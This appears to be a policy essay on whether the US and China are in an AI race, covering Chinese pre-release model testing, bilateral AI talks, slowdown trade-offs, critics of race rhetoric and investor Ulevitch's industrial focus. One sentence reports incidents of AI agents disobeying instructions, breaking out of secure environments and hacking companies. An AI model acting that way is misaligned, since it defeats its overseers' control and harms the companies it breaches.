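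Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, says that since 2023 companies in China have had to register generative AI models with the government and test them before offering them to the public. Testers ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as "incitement to subvert state power," and it must answer at least 90 percent of them acceptably. At first some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. Even so, China's leading labs then largely caught up with American ones. Sheehan does not credit the rules for this. He thinks talent, capital and computing power matter much more than regulation, and that regulators became faster and more reasonable with practice.

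This is good evidence that a country can test models before release and remain competitive, but weaker evidence about Amodei's wait. The Chinese rules apply to models that the public uses, so a lab could keep training its next model while officials examined the last one. The rules were also mainly meant for censorship, which the Communist Party wanted regardless of what America did. China's willingness to regulate chatbots does not show that it would hold back its best models for safety while America did the same.

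The two governments have at least started talking. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke afterwards of guardrails that balance "the most innovation and the highest level of safety," according to the Washington Examiner's *The AI race America can actually win* (2026). Graylin thinks the two sides have common ground because both fear terrorists and hackers getting hold of powerful models. He suggests that they set up hotlines, so that neither mistakes a criminal attack for a government one, and warn each other about security flaws in their banks and power grids.

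Before the leaders met again at the White House in September, Hyams urged them to make safety a shared priority in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026). Axios reported that the United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The leaders met in Shenzhen in November, where Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control."

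None of this commits China to slow down, so for now an American government should assume that if it slowed down, it would do so alone. That supports a16z's case against a unilateral slowdown but not against a mutual one. Astral Codex Ten notes that even the campaign group Pause AI mainly wants an international treaty that China would sign. The hard part would be checking that both sides complied, and labs in either country could have strong reasons to cheat.

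### Weighing the lead against the danger

A slowdown can have drawbacks and still be worthwhile. Suppose waiting raised the chance of China overtaking the United States by two percentage points, and an AI catastrophe would be twice as bad as being overtaken. Waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than one point. Andreessen's claim that Chinese dominance is the greatest risk amounts to a judgment about how likely and how bad these outcomes are, but the claim doesn't include estimates of either.

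Sacks comes closer to an argument when he says there is "very little evidence" for the catastrophe that regulators fear, and compares the mood to a "moral panic." Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, makes a similar case in a July 2026 a16z episode (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, in *Steven Sinofsky*). He argues that governments are regulating AI before they understand it, and that existing laws may already cover many of its risks. Existing law can punish a company after its model harms someone, but that helps little if the harm is very large. The evidence has also grown since Sacks spoke. Hyams, who sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI regulation, lists recent incidents in which AI agents disobeyed instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. These incidents fall well short of catastrophe, but they are failures of control,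 and a faster schedule leaves less time to fix them.

People who care only about beating China still have a reason to accept some delay. Alexander points out that governments overreact after disasters, and thinks even a small AI attack could affect the AI industry the way September 11 affected aviation. If American AI companies caused an accident, the resulting rules could reduce their lead much more than the tests they now oppose.

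## What do critics of the "race" framing say?

Critics of the "race" framing do not seem to have responded to Ulevitch by name. They write about Silicon Valley in general, or about a16z and its founders, so their arguments apply to him only where he shares the view they attack. He shares part of it, since he considers China America's most important rival and thinks national survival is at stake. But he worries more about batteries and missile parts than about AGI, so some objections that weaken his firm's case do little to weaken his own.

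### Is China running the same race?

In the May 2026 Transformer investigation, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu argues that Silicon Valley has given Washington a false picture of what China wants. Much of the article relies on a then-forthcoming paper by Liu, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. The paper is probably *When the chips are down*, by the same four people, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites.

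Liu's main evidence is China's AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI plan, which never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get AI into as many industries as possible, mostly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralize the country's computing power, which Liu considers necessary for a serious state attempt at AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in the institution's *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026).

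*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

There is some evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI. Liu replies that they invest far less than Western labs: Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But having less money doesn't mean the Chinese labs are less ambitious. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Xi Jinping ordered China in 2018 to take the "high ground in critical and core AI technologies." Beijing could also be hiding a larger AGI program, but the data centers would be hard to conceal.

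China could threaten the United States even if it doesn't want AGI. In April 2026 testimony to a House committee, published by Brookings, Chan said that Chinese military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defense. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, described such uses in the interview *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). Existing AI can search satellite images for targets, recommend which weapon to use, and guide the kind of jam-resistant drone that Ulevitch describes.

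This objection mostly helps Ulevitch, because the rival he describes is a China that cares more about factories than AGI. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former White House official, said in the same Brookings discussion, "While we are looking for benchmarks, they are wiring the factory floor." Kahl said that China installed 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 35,000. According to Chan, robotics is also a key target of a new $138 billion Chinese state venture fund.

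The critics have a point about motive. Kahl thinks Beijing is comfortable with robots replacing workers because China's population is aging and shrinking. If so, Ulevitch is wrong to suggest that China builds its industries mainly as "strategic weapons." But Beijing can still use them that way, as it did when it cut off Skydio's battery supply.

### Could the talk create the race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction," partly because it could come true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start once the idea of a race takes hold.

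American chip controls may already have had an effect like this. China has wanted to lead in semiconductors since at least 2014, but Chan testified that two rounds of American restrictions kicked that effort "into high gear." Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese-made chips had nearly 41 percent. Edelman wonders whether American actions strengthened the nationalists in Beijing who wanted this anyway, but says "we may never know." This is better evidence about export controls than about rhetoric, since Washington could stop talking about a race and keep the controls.

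The evidence that talk alone does harm is more anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he called for cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists. But the two governments have since begun official talks on AI, so race talk has not made cooperation impossible.

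Chris Hyams, the former chief executive of the job site Indeed, looks to the Cold War for a better model. After the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, Hyams writes, the United States led a huge international collaboration rather than scrapping regulation and paying private companies to build weapons as fast as possible. But the two countries raced while they cooperated. The American arsenal grew from about 170 nuclear warheads in 1949 to more than 31,000 in 1967, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

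Kahl expects the same with AI. He thinks rivalry between states and between companies has "baked in" the race, and he doubts that either country will slow down. But he sees a "narrow path" to cooperation on a few catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. He says the Communist Party is obsessed with control and doesn't want AI it can't control. As an example, Hyams cites China's minister of state security, who argued in September 2026 that AI threatens party rule and called for tighter control. Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks with the Chinese, told Brookings (2026) that anxiety about AI seems to unite the two countries.

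Agreement with Beijing is hard to reach. According to Kahl, the Biden administration repeatedly tried to start a conversation, but Beijing tended to ask for something first, such as an end to export controls. It took years to reach one meaningful agreement, in November 2024, that humans and not AI should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Like the critics, Kahl thinks that America's lead in chips gives it time, and that the race will go fast enough without anyone hyping it.

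Ulevitch's version is less likely to start a race to superintelligence, because an American gyroscope factory gives Beijing little reason to build superintelligence. But one country's push for self-reliance can also prompt the other's. China is building its own chip industry partly because Washington restricted its chip supply, and Ulevitch wants American batteries partly because Beijing cut off battery supplies to Skydio, which had sold drones to Taiwan. If both countries succeed, neither can easily coerce the other by stopping shipments. They would also lose less trade by going to war, so they would have less reason to avoid it.

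The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that zero-sum thinking about AI makes conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan. Ulevitch's answer is deterrence, which Kahl's reading of the war in Ukraine partly supports. Drones there have mostly helped the defender, so Kahl thinks large numbers of cheap ones could deter China from trying to land on Taiwan. That is a good argument for making drones and missiles at home, but a much weaker one for separating the two economies in all eight of the sectors Ulevitch wants investors to favor.

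### Who gains from it?

Technology companies used China as an argument against regulation years before ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces the argument through fights over antitrust and privacy law. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies." In 2021 twelve former defense and intelligence officials wrote to Congress that antitrust bills would hurt America in its technology contest with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to Big Tech.

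AI companies have also cited China as a reason to give them money. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up, according to Transformer. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China in every proposal it made.

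Shahid Khan Naeem argues in Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) that the rivalry gives Silicon Valley "crucial insulation from democracy." He points out that the industry was much less keen on confronting China during Trump's first term, when it feared losing Chinese customers. He notes that Beijing has been far harsher with its own technology companies. It blocked a $37 billion share offering after the billionaire Jack Ma criticized financial regulators, and the wider crackdown wiped out about $2 trillion in market value. Like Beijing's testing rules, the crackdown didn't stop Chinese AI companies from coming close to the American ones.

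Hyams calls the argument a "self-serving con." He says people who want faster AI turned to China because their older claim, that delaying AI amounts to murder, was failing politically. That doesn't fit Andreessen, whose essay calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI came out in June 2023, four months before he made the murder comparison in a manifesto.

The political scientist Henry Farrell offers a more careful account in Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century*. He responds to Andreessen and Horowitz's 2024 manifesto for startups, which said the 21st century could be a "Second American Century." Farrell thinks a16z was partly "talking its book," or promoting its own investments, and Andreessen has said that the firm's advocacy for startups involves self-interest. But Farrell says it would be a mistake to see only cynicism, because "there is ideology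 at work here too."

Ulevitch's claims can be true even if he has a stake in them, and his critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has close links with Anthropic and, under its earlier name, funded think tanks that Liu says shaped Biden's China policy. Skydio's battery shortage is real regardless of who owns shares in the company. Ulevitch's stake matters more when he makes claims that outsiders can't check, such as how well his investments are doing or how soon robots will transform manufacturing.

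The objection applies to Ulevitch's requests for government contracts and easier procurement, but he hasn't publicly used China to argue against AI safety rules. One reader of Farrell's essay suggested that investors became interested in defense again when cheap money ran out in late 2022, but Ulevitch made his first defense investment in 2019. He might agree with part of AI Now's argument. AI Now praises a Biden executive order for responding to foreign monopolies with more competition at home, which is roughly what Ulevitch wants for startups that compete with established weapons makers.

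AI Now's more troubling warning for Ulevitch is that governments come to see companies as "strategic national assets" and hesitate to regulate them. American Dynamism includes weapons makers and Flock Safety, a license plate camera company. Rules on how long police may keep records of drivers' movements have almost nothing to do with China, but calling all these companies servants of the national interest could make such rules harder to pass.

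### What would winning mean?

Chan says the idea of an AI race "flattens everything." He expects the United States to stay ahead in software, because Chinese labs can't match its spending on research and computing power, but China to move faster in robots, drones and driverless vehicles. China makes most of the parts and has the world's largest manufacturing industry to use the machines in. Working robots also produce data for training new ones.

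Even the race for the best model has no obvious winner. In 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Liu and Widder argue in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026) that the preoccupation with who is winning "leaves basic questions unasked."

Kahl divides the contest into five. The table gives his view of each in late 2025, next to its place in Ulevitch's argument.

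| Contest | Where it stood, according to Kahl | Place in Ulevitch's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Building the most capable AI | America ahead by months in models and probably years in chips | Small |
| Spreading AI through the economy | China well ahead in factories and robots | Central |
| Supplying AI to other countries | Closer; American companies follow the market, while Beijing subsidizes complete packages | Mostly limited to defense equipment |
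| Using AI in government and the military | Kahl names no leader | Central for weapons |
| A race to the bottom that ends in catastrophe | Both countries should avoid it | He seems not to have discussed it |

Countries can compete without a finish line, as companies do for decades. Kahl describes competition with China as "more verb than outcome." He says some hawks want to contain China until its government collapses, as the Soviet Union's did, but he considers that infeasible and probably reckless. He instead wants the United States to stay secure, prosperous and in control of its future while China remains a great power. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the rivalry is imaginary, but it gives Washington no way to decide how much to spend or when it has done enough.

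Ulevitch doesn't give a clear finish line either. He has talked about America winning the next century of technology, which is too vague to test. His statistic about 64 critical technologies shows who is ahead, but he doesn't say how many of them America needs to lead in.

His examples suggest a more useful goal, which is for the United States to be able to get essential goods even if China stops shipping them. This is a threshold rather than a race, because China could reach the same goal without America losing. It can also be measured. For gyroscopes, the Pentagon could estimate how many it would need in a year of war and compare that with its stocks and what factories in America and reachable allied countries could supply. Ulevitch's example of 10,000 missiles comes close to such an estimate, but he doesn't say how long the war would last or how quickly factories would have to replace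 the missiles. With those numbers, the government could work out how much new capacity to pay for and which of his eight sectors need it least.
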